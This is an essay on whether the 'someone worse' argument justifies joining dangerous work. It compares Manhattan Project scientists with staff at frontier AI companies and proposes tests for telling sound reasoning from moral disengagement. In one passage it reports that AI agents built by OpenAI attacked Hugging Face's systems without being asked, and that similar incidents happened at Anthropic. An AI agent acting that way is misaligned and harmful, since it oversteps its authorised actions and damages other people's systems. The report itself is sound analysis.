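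Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had been among the first to press for an American bomb, then wrote a petition to the president. His first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked the president to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard softened it to attract more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), says that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack on America. It asks the president not to use the bomb unless he has published the surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima, according to the introduction to Szilard's text in *Szilard Petition* (1945).

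Signing carried some risk. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when a signer had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. Army orders also made it hard for scientists to find out who agreed with them. Younger scientists in Chicago could meet only in twos and threes, and one of them, John Simpson, did not know that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions. Wilson carried technical news between Chicago and Los Alamos about once a month and heard talk of a demonstration, but he never learned that scientists in Chicago had formally proposed one.

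The contrast between the two laboratories suggests that people were more likely to reconsider when they had time. But Chicago also had Franck and Szilard, and its scientists could oppose the bombing without abandoning unfinished work, so the slower pace may not have been the main reason for the difference.

### Rationalisation or a response to new facts

Scientists who stayed after May 1945 faced a different decision than they had in 1943. The bomb was nearly finished, the war with Japan was still killing people, and nobody could erase other countries' knowledge that such a weapon was possible. Wellerstein points out that the project's aim had shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which can make Szilard and others who first urged the work and later opposed the bombing look as if they had changed their minds. The shift also gave those who stayed a reason to look for a new justification,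 and may have provided a good one.

Letters or diaries from before November 1944 would help to distinguish reasons the physicists already held from later rationalisations. If a physicist wrote in 1943 that the bomb might shorten the war with Japan, Germany's defeat removed only one of that physicist's two reasons. If the Japanese war first appeared in the physicist's reasoning after the German threat ended, rationalisation is more likely, though not certain. Wilson's recollections suggest he was closer to the second case. But he was speaking 37 years after Hiroshima, and remorse may have made him too hard on his younger self. Feynman's interview dates from 1981 and Rotblat's article from 1985, so they have the same weakness. The Franck Report and the petition are better evidence of what people thought at the time, but they record the views of those who objected.

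The new reasons are also more credible if they affected what people did. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, almost twelve weeks before the first test. Anyone who had stayed so that its delegates would know about the bomb should have asked again whether to stay when the delegates met without knowing. Wilson did at least favour a demonstration, as the argument required. Similarly, a scientist who stayed to save lives should have cared whether Japan might surrender without an atomic attack. One who cited American lives but took no interest in the alternatives would look more like someone who just wanted to finish the work. The petition's signers asked for the terms of surrender to be made public, which is some sign that they cared about the alternatives.

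The case shows that people can join dangerous work because of a worse rival and continue after the rival has gone. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted how many scientists had joined mainly because of Germany, and those who wanted to leave faced wartime secrecy and pressure that few civilian engineers meet. It also doesn't show that the original fear was an excuse, since a German bomb was a reasonable worry in 1942. Rotblat, who from the start had opposed using the bomb except to deter Hitler from using one, wrote of a similar situation arising, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

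## AI companies and the changing case against their rivals

Germany's defeat removed the rival that had brought many physicists to Los Alamos, but in the AI industry the number of rivals has grown. Since 2015, several groups have started AI companies partly because they distrusted an existing one, and the companies they distrusted are still competing. Two of the new companies promised to stop under certain conditions, but both promises now look weaker.

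### Companies founded against a rival

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces his suggestion that Y Combinator might start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the fifty or so best people. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the staff would be paid like start-up employees.

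Altman stated premise 1 of the "someone worse" argument, that somebody will build the technology regardless, and implied premise 2, but he did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk was more specific the following year. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing that it would be "really bad news" if Google's laboratory DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders also planned rules to make their own company safer. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

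In 2021 a group of former OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic. Most accounts say they left over disagreements about safety, though personal conflicts may have mattered too. Amodei now describes the founding idea without naming a worse developer. He writes that a company that built AI carefully could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. But he wrote this five years later, when he was asking the same rivals to cooperate, so it may not fully reflect how the founders saw OpenAI when they left.

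Musk started xAI in 2023, and his reasons are less well documented. According to Fortune (2023), he had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google's dominance of AI, and later complained about what it had become. But Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's founders as saying that Musk had tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, and that he told them they would fail, "started a competitor" and then sued them.

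### Self-favouring judgement or real differences

These judgements are compatible, since OpenAI could have been a better developer than Google, and Anthropic and xAI could both have been better than OpenAI. Each founder was also likely to think poorly of an existing company, because people who were happy with the existing ones had less reason to start another. We would see the same sequence whether the founders judged their rivals accurately or flattered themselves.

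OpenAI's later history is better evidence. Altman's alternative to Google was to be a nonprofit whose technology belonged to the world. OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit business, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it removed the word "safely" from its mission. Premise 2 is about who will cause more harm when the technology arrives, which could be a decade after the founding, when both companies have spent years competing for money and staff. OpenAI's founders seem to have been too confident that their company would stay as they designed it. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they knew it better than Altman knew Google, but they could predict their own company's future no better than he could predict OpenAI's.

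The companies do differ in some ways. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted access to its AI for military use. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*.

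The episode is an unusually clear case of a rival filling a gap, and Anthropic refused anyway. It could have argued, as Boris Johnson did about arms sales, that it should supply the military because a less scrupulous supplier otherwise would. So Anthropic doesn't think the prospect of a worse replacement justifies everything. A critic could fairly ask why it justifies building superintelligence, where the harm might be far greater. Anthropic's best answer is probably that it can still influence how the industry builds superintelligence, but could not control what the military did with unrestricted access.

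The new companies added competitors without displacing the developers their founders were worried about, and Google and OpenAI are both still at the frontier. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and that is still undecided. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise attributes a race-like dynamic to the split between them. These are journalists' judgements and can't be tested, though they agree with the 2016 model, in which an extra team tends to make everyone less careful.

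Most likely, the founders were right about some of their differences from their rivals but overestimated how long those differences would last. They also seem to have given less thought to how their own entry would affect the race.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company that takes part only because its rivals are worse ought to stop if a rival turns out to be careful. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 Charter because it was concerned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case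 by case, but the promise would typically apply once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

The clause gave up something valuable, since the company closest to AGI could expect enormous profits and influence. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and its staff had a strong incentive to find fault. The trigger also works badly in a close race. If Anthropic had a 55 per cent chance of reaching AGI within two years and OpenAI were a few months ahead or behind, OpenAI would have about the same chance and could say that Anthropic was not going to get there first. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether Anthropic has ever fit the clause's description.

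In the same Charter, OpenAI said that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI changes society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave it a reason to stay ahead even if no rival was worse, and the two commitments would have conflicted as soon as a careful competitor took the lead.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not mention stepping aside. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much looser commitment. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but gives no reason for leaving out the promise to step aside. Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer do so. That may be true in practice, but OpenAI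 does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, which was still in the Charter on its website in June 2026.

Altman's view of the danger had also changed. In 2015 he wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI first. In an April 2026 blog post, which Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued that the solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. On that view, it matters less whether OpenAI would be a better holder than its rivals. OpenAI still went on competing, but now gave broad access as its reason.

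### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. The policy made an exception for emergencies that a reckless developer might cause, but otherwise the commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

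Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3 of the policy, in early 2026. It argued, as quoted in PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. Under the new version, Anthropic still intends to delay development when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but it may resume once the lead is gone.

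Anthropic has in effect made its promise to wait conditional on the "someone worse" argument, since it will wait only as long as this does not let a rival overtake it. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise probably requires a pause of a few months at most. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead.

Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, but the company could have given the same reason in 2023, when several less cautious developers were already training large models. Anthropic may have hoped then that competitors would bind themselves in the same way, and later learned that they would not. It may also have found the promise easy to make while dangerous models were far off, and harder to keep as they came closer. The timing is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the change of mind was honest or convenient.

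*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who points out that Anthropic also created a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. That omission matters because companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. Amodei replied to Calvin that the company needed the flexibility.

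After dropping the promise, Anthropic still showed more restraint than its policy required. It delayed its next pretraining run in November, although no incident had forced it to. But outsiders can't hold the company to a delay like this as they could to a promise, because the company chose how long it would last.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in about August 2026. In an open letter published on 26 November, he said he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it.

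In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable, including progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He says safety policies gave way to competitive pressure, and cites the company's abandoned promise to pause.

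Zarkesh was not there at the beginning, so his account of the early years must be partly second-hand, but other evidence supports it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities work and had held back the first Claude. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an old podcast in which Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than those of other organisations. The third stage of Zarkesh's account is more contentious. Amodei wrote in September that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". But Calvin's list includes heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research and a claim that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call to slow down.

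Zarkesh traces the change to altruism rather than greed. He thinks that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. If such people believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and compromising on safety to stay ahead becomes easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. The disengagement view predicts this redirected guilt, in which slowing down feels irresponsible.

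He also argues that the belief gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, and of Altman in particular. Much of the company's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust others to lead, so that justification weakens if it judges them more charitably.

The formula for the net benefit of taking part shows how strong this incentive could be. On the invented figures used earlier, taking part lowers the risk of disaster by 0.5 points if the rival is 5 points more dangerous than Anthropic. If the rival improves and is only 3 points more dangerous, taking part raises the risk by 0.1 points. The world is safer because the rival improved, but Anthropic's staff have lost their reason for racing. The rival may even have improved by following Anthropic's example, in which case Anthropic's success has weakened its own case for staying ahead.

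Zarkesh found the same incentive in himself. He writes that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that for them "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He had begun to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while he still worked there, but he did not appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Carlsmith's precautions against fooling himself depend on noticing from the inside that his thinking has changed in this way. Zarkesh says he largely missed this change in himself, although he was already looking critically at the company.

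Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish the perplexity of its base models as a step by a rival that deserves credit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows how fast pretraining is improving. Companies guard such figures closely, and OpenAI released its own without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but he admits that OpenAI may favour limits based on perplexity because they would suit the company, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Any method of slowing down will face reasonable objections, and he worries that even Anthropic may struggle to separate those objections from its competitive interests.

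Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with setting precedents for transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of the risks. He praises its recent sacrifices, which include moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and thinks it is extraordinarily well placed to do good if it stops basing its case on pessimism about competitors. But he still finds its net effect hard to justify. In his view, it sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of better ones. He thinks its hawkish attitude toward rivals and China has also hampered cooperation.

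This testimony comes from one former employee, who formed his present views during three months of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media. He may have absorbed their biases as he once absorbed his colleagues'. Someone who has resigned also has a reason to believe that resigning was right. Jacob Coxon gave a similar account of how competition affects the company. "If you’re under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Giving up his equity suggests that he meant it, but two people who chose to leave are not a fair sample of the staff.

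Anthropic does not appear to have answered Zarkesh publicly, but some of what Amodei had already written is evidence against Zarkesh's argument. When agents built by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, Amodei could easily have presented OpenAI as the dangerous rival. He instead warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. His response is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic has to think badly of its competitors, though it only shows what the company says in public.

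### Amodei's proposals to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, many senior people at rival companies were asking for the same thing. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Fortune (2026). Signing is easy, but the signatures make it harder for anyone at these companies to claim that their rivals' leaders don't see the danger.

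In September Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

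His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for anyone else.

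The rivals responded more warmly than one would expect from the "someone worse" argument. Altman promptly supported the essay, and OpenAI disclosed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. So the essay did not start the cooperation, though it may have encouraged it. Altman said in an interview for Oreskovic's (2026) *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside.

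Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The legal risk gives companies a real reason to be cautious about joint action, but it could also serve as an excuse for a company that would rather not slow down.

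In November Amodei set out what a law should require. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit it to independent testing, and the government could block dangerous models, including ones a company used only internally. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone.

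Lifland supports much of this but doubts that it is nearly enough. His group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait across the industry would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, but he thinks many years are needed. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to reach a deal with China, and to resume slowly only if China seems determined to race regardless. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means, so it is easy to support and hard to argue about.

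rahulxyz is more dismissive. He writes that the heads of the same companies signed a statement about extinction in 2023 and then did approximately nothing to slow down, and that they released more capable models soon after the September essay. He concludes that people should ignore whatever the companies say about risk. This goes too far. Amodei had said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting, and rahulxyz was writing two weeks after the essay, before Anthropic delayed its next model. But he has identified a real problem with the idea, because a commitment that allows a company to keep releasing better models is very hard to break.

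Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. The rival in the argument has changed from Google in 2015 to OpenAI and then to the Chinese state. This may be because China really is the worst of them. But if the argument still works after each change of rival, it can keep a company in the race indefinitely. As noted earlier, this version also supports an American lead more than Anthropic's part in it.

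### Effects of being at the frontier

Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are probably the best recent example in support of his claim. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, the White House's accord with AI companies recommended similar steps later that month, and by early December OpenAI allowed them in at least some form, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This sequence is consistent with OpenAI copying a good practice. But the Hugging Face incident had given OpenAI its own reason to invite outsiders in, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Anthropic.

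This influence depended on Anthropic having frontier models. Evaluators would learn much less about dangerous AI from a company whose models were years behind, and OpenAI would have felt little pressure to match such a company. The six-week delay also depended on Anthropic having a frontier model to delay.

The link is weaker for legislation. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and that it argued for a stronger version when regulation was very unpopular. Politicians may listen more closely to a company that would have to obey the law, but advocates who don't build models also campaign for such laws. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

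Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. It later shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. By November he was arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz). Criticism from outside the industry may well have helped to change his position, in which case it raised Anthropic's own standards.

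The harms that Zarkesh describes come from the same position. Chinese developers can learn from Claude's outputs only because Claude is worth copying, and OpenAI and Google hurry only because Anthropic is close to them. A company further behind would cause less of both harms, though it would also have less influence. Anthropic has not always acknowledged this option. After the White House accord, it said that "you can’t do safety from second place", one of the remarks that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled better.

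Calvin's list begins with Anthropic's in-house chip design team and its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei regards these as ordinary business, and they are ordinary for a company that wants to lead. But if Anthropic's good influence depends on leading, it also depends on the chips and computing power, so anyone who counts the copied safety practices as a benefit also has to count this spending's effect on the race as a harm.

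## How to tell sound reasoning from disengagement

An engineer who works at a frontier AI company because she thinks a rival is worse may be reasoning well or making an excuse. We cannot tell which from Bandura's mechanisms, because several also fit honest arguments. Calling her argument moral disengagement assumes that the work is wrong, which she denies.

### Whether the theory presupposes wrongdoing

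Dahl and Waltzer make this objection in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (2018), their review of Bandura's book on the theory. They point out that people often break one moral principle to keep another, for example by lying to protect somebody's life. Such a person still cares about honesty but has decided that the life matters more. Yet in the study of American attitudes around September 11, the researchers treated agreeing that a country may use military force when this prevents more suffering than it causes as a sign of disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer doubt that endorsing the D-Day landings, for example, would threaten anyone's self-respect.

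The "someone worse" argument has the same form as that statement about military force. If researchers scored it the same way, everyone who made the argument would count as disengaged, including anyone who was right.

Some of Bandura's examples also depend on his own opinions. When a German minister for family affairs expressed delight that the birth rate had risen, he accused her of giving moral legitimacy to a harmful practice, because he believed the world was overpopulated. Someone who doesn't share that belief will see nothing harmful in what she was praising. Dahl and Waltzer suggest that "moral misengagement", the wrongful application of moral considerations, would be an equally good name for what Bandura describes. They accept that right and wrong exist, but they don't think psychologists can discover them through research.

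Bandura accepts that violence can sometimes be right, and notes that people devised the principles of just war to specify when force is justified. But he worries that people are so good at justifying violence that they can defend any cruelty in moral terms. In a reply printed after Dahl and Waltzer's review, he repeats his complaint that other theories neglect the gap between moral thought and action. We can identify such a gap, however, only if we agree on what a person's standards require. Nearly everyone agrees on this when a pupil hits a classmate, but there is no such agreement when an engineer trains a model.

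The same evidence can also fit both accounts. Dahl and Waltzer describe interviews in which nearly all the college students said cheating is generally wrong, and all of them remembered cheating. About half said they hadn't thought they were doing anything wrong at the time. The interviewers took this to mean the students had been unsure what counted as cheating, but students who had excused their own cheating could equally remember it that way.

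Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, faced the labelling problem when they surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. They asked how concerned respondents would be if, for example, their work served military purposes or their employer invaded people's privacy. The researchers coded the most common type of explanation, given by 18 per cent of respondents, as moral disengagement. One student wasn't worried about surveillance because companies watch millions of people and "I don't have anything to hide". The researchers may be right that this plays down the harm, but the student may just disagree with them about surveillance. The researchers acknowledge that their survey assumed which issues count as ethical concerns.

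Another student gave a crude version of the "someone worse" argument, saying that the company would otherwise hire a cheaper worker from India and "put out infinitely worse stuff". "Worse" here probably means badly made rather than more harmful. A third student wrote that more money means "further compromised morals. Unfortunately". This student might take the same job as the other two, but called it a compromise, and so still seems to be judging the choice by their own moral standards.

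We can define moral disengagement by the person's own moral judgment rather than the researcher's. It is then reasoning that moves someone from "it is wrong for me to do this" to "this isn't wrong" or "I'm not responsible for it". To detect it, researchers would have to compare what the person thought before and after. A single questionnaire about a general readiness to make excuses can't show that change. Even with the comparison, researchers would need to know what changed the person's mind, because an engineer who learned that a rival was reckless might have a good reason to go from "wrong" to "not wrong".

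### Comforting beliefs that are true

An engineer's belief that a rival is reckless can be true even if it relieves her. But if she believes this because it relieves her, her belief is poor evidence about the rival.

Suppose that half of all rivals are worse than the companies they compete with. An engineer has a 90 per cent chance of concluding that her company's rival is worse if it is, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. When she says that it is worse, the chance that she is right is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. A colleague who badly wants to believe that the rival is worse has a 90 per cent chance of concluding that it is, whether or not it's true. When he says that it is worse, the chance that he is right is still 50 per cent, so we have learned nothing about the rival from him, even if he turns out to be right.

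So it helps to ask what a person would believe if the rival were better than it is.

### "Everyone's doing it"

In 1991 the business ethicists Ronald Green and Richard De George debated an argument similar to the replacement excuse, "everyone's doing it." Green thought it could justify conduct that would otherwise be wrong, but only under certain conditions, and that other moral reasons could still override it. He was especially concerned with the hard choices managers face because of what their competitors do. De George's response, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), starts from the ordinary view that the claim justifies nothing. Children try it on their parents without success, and companies try it in countries where everyone else pays bribes. De George adds that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it held ten just men, and did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone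 else did. Green replied in *Everyone's Doing It* (1991).

A manager who pays a bribe could defend it on two grounds, that refusing would cost the company too much and that it would leave the country just as corrupt. The first applies poorly to frontier AI, because many engineers could find other well-paid work, and a company that says it exists to make AI safer can't treat its own survival as the goal. The second does apply, but the "someone worse" argument needs a stronger claim, that refusing would make the outcome worse rather than leave it unchanged.

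The number of others doing the same thing hardly matters to the "someone worse" argument, which could justify taking part if even one rival is reckless, but not if all of them are as careful as the engineer's own company. The manager who pays bribes can also point to bribes that competitors already pay, whereas the engineer has to predict what a rival would do if her company stayed out.

### Tests of the belief

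If an engineer stays because a rival is careless, evidence that the rival has become careful should weaken her reason for staying. Someone who needs the rival to be worse in order to justify staying will explain the evidence away or find another rival. At Los Alamos, many people who had joined because of the German threat found other reasons to stay when it ended. Some people do respond to unwelcome facts. In the student survey, Abdalla and colleagues told respondents that companies they had applied to engaged in practices they had said would concern them, and 55 per cent said they were now less likely to apply.

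This test can make a sensible person look stubborn. A rival can publicise a safety audit and hide its worst results, so an engineer may be right to be unimpressed by it. New rivals also appear, and one may really be dangerous. A better test is to ask her in advance what would change her mind, and then see whether it does.

We can also ask whether she judges the rival by the standard she applies to her own company. Bandura observes that each side in a conflict tends to sanctify its own militant acts and condemn the other's. He adds that in a long quarrel, people can pick out a defensive move by the other side and call it the original provocation. Staff at an AI company could do this by saying the race began with a rival's rushed release and leaving out their own earlier release.

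People may underestimate the scruples of others in their field, too. Abdalla and colleagues found that 26 per cent of final-year students and recent graduates had no concern about working for a company known to harm people's mental health, but 43 per cent thought that "no concern" best described their field. Some of this gap could exist because the respondents really were more conscientious than their peers. If engineers similarly underestimate the scruples of a rival's staff, they will think the rival is more callous than it is.

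The engineer can judge her own company and its rival by the same standard and fairly reach different verdicts, because one may be more careful. But she sees unpublished safety work at her own company and not at the rival's, so she could still be misled.

Another check is whether people with nothing at stake reach the same estimate. If they think a rival is as dangerous as the engineer does, self-interest is a less likely explanation for her estimate. Falk and colleagues used such observers to check their participants' beliefs. Dahl and Waltzer make the related point that people accept some violations of moral principles even in imaginary dilemmas, where they have no misconduct of their own to excuse.

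But it is hard to find people who know enough about AI companies and have nothing at stake. Former employees have a stake in defending their resignations, as campaigners do in defending their campaigns. If outsiders rely on what the companies publish, their agreement adds little. Even those who agree about the danger might not agree that it justifies taking part.

### Tests of conduct

Bandura thinks people may not notice themselves disengaging, because it happens gradually. Someone who wrote down beforehand what would make them leave can compare their current standards with the ones they had when they joined. An engineer might write that she will leave if her company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests. If the "someone worse" argument is her real reason for staying, she should be able to say when it would no longer apply.

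Such a condition is useless if it is too vague to be met or if she can quietly drop it. The AI companies' promises to pause or step aside looked firmer when they made them than they do now. She may have good reason to change a condition if she has learned something important since writing it. The change is more suspicious if she makes it just as the condition is about to apply, or avoids telling the people who saw the original.

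A company that claims to be more careful than its rival has to act differently at some point. If the two would make the same decision every time, it matters little which of them leads. The difference should require a real sacrifice, because any company can publish a statement of principles. The same goes for an individual, who might lose a promotion for raising a safety objection.

Sacrifices can be misleading evidence, however. They may improve a person's reputation, which makes them less of a sacrifice, and people also give up a great deal for bad causes. A person may also treat one sacrifice as permission to behave worse later, as Bartling and colleagues suspected their participants did. Someone who has sacrificed nothing may not have had occasion to.

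The remaining test is whether the person or company supports rules that would bind them and everyone else. Bradley and Saad discuss companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds because their competitors would. They point out that if every company disregarded this reason, the competition would ease and the reason would weaken. Somebody who takes part only because of the competition should therefore welcome a rule that ends it. If they oppose every such rule, they probably have another reason for taking part.

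A company risks little by supporting a rule that has no chance of passing, and a large company may welcome one that mainly burdens smaller competitors. A company can also oppose a law honestly, because the law may be badly drafted or impossible to enforce. The best evidence of sound reasoning is support for a specific rule that would delay the company's own next model.

### Two engineers at the same company

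Suppose that Ingrid and Paul are engineers on the same team. In January both say they stay because their company's main rival would be 5 percentage points more likely than their company to cause a catastrophe if it led. With the invented figures used earlier for the net benefit of taking part, a 5-point difference means their company lowers the risk by half a point. If the difference were below about 3.3 points, their company would do more harm than good.

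In June the rival lets in outside evaluators and delays a model after they find a fault. Ingrid reads their report and lowers her estimate from 5 points to 3. That is below the break-even point, so by her own reckoning the company is making the world slightly less safe. Paul says the rival delayed its model for publicity. When their own company delayed a model in March, he said the delay proved how responsible the company was.

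When Ingrid took the job, she wrote to her sister that she would look for other work if her estimate fell below 3.5 points. Paul said he would leave "if things got out of hand", but he can no longer say what he meant. Paul has asked only his colleagues about the difference, while Ingrid has asked two university researchers with no ties to either company, who put it at between 2 and 4 points.

In April Ingrid refused to approve a safety test that she thought was inadequate, and she lost a promotion because of it. Paul has given up nothing, but nobody has asked him to approve a test. Both have signed a letter calling for a law to limit the training of large models. Ingrid wants the law to cover their company's next model, whereas Paul wants it to exempt companies with good safety records, and his aim is to exempt theirs.

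Some of the evidence against Paul is weak, because he hasn't had Ingrid's opportunity to make a sacrifice and it can be reasonable to distrust a competitor's publicity. But he interprets the same conduct differently depending on which company it comes from, he can't say what would make him leave, and the rule he supports would exempt his employer. He would probably call the rival worse whatever it did. Ingrid changed her belief in response to the evidence, even though that removed a good reason for keeping her job.

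Ingrid starts looking for other work. In December, a leak reveals that the rival had hidden its most dangerous model from the evaluators. The true difference was 6 points, so with the other figures unchanged, the company had been lowering the risk by 0.8 points. Paul had been right about the rival and Ingrid wrong. But she had reasoned well from misleading evidence, while he would have said the same thing even if the evaluators had seen everything.

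Ingrid and Paul worked for the same company, so we cannot use their different test results, or the sincerity of either, to judge whether it should exist. Staff like Paul do make a company somewhat more dangerous, because they are less likely to notice when it ought to stop. But to judge whether the company should exist, we would need to know who would lead without it, how much it speeds up its rivals and whether it makes them more careful. We would also have to decide whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.
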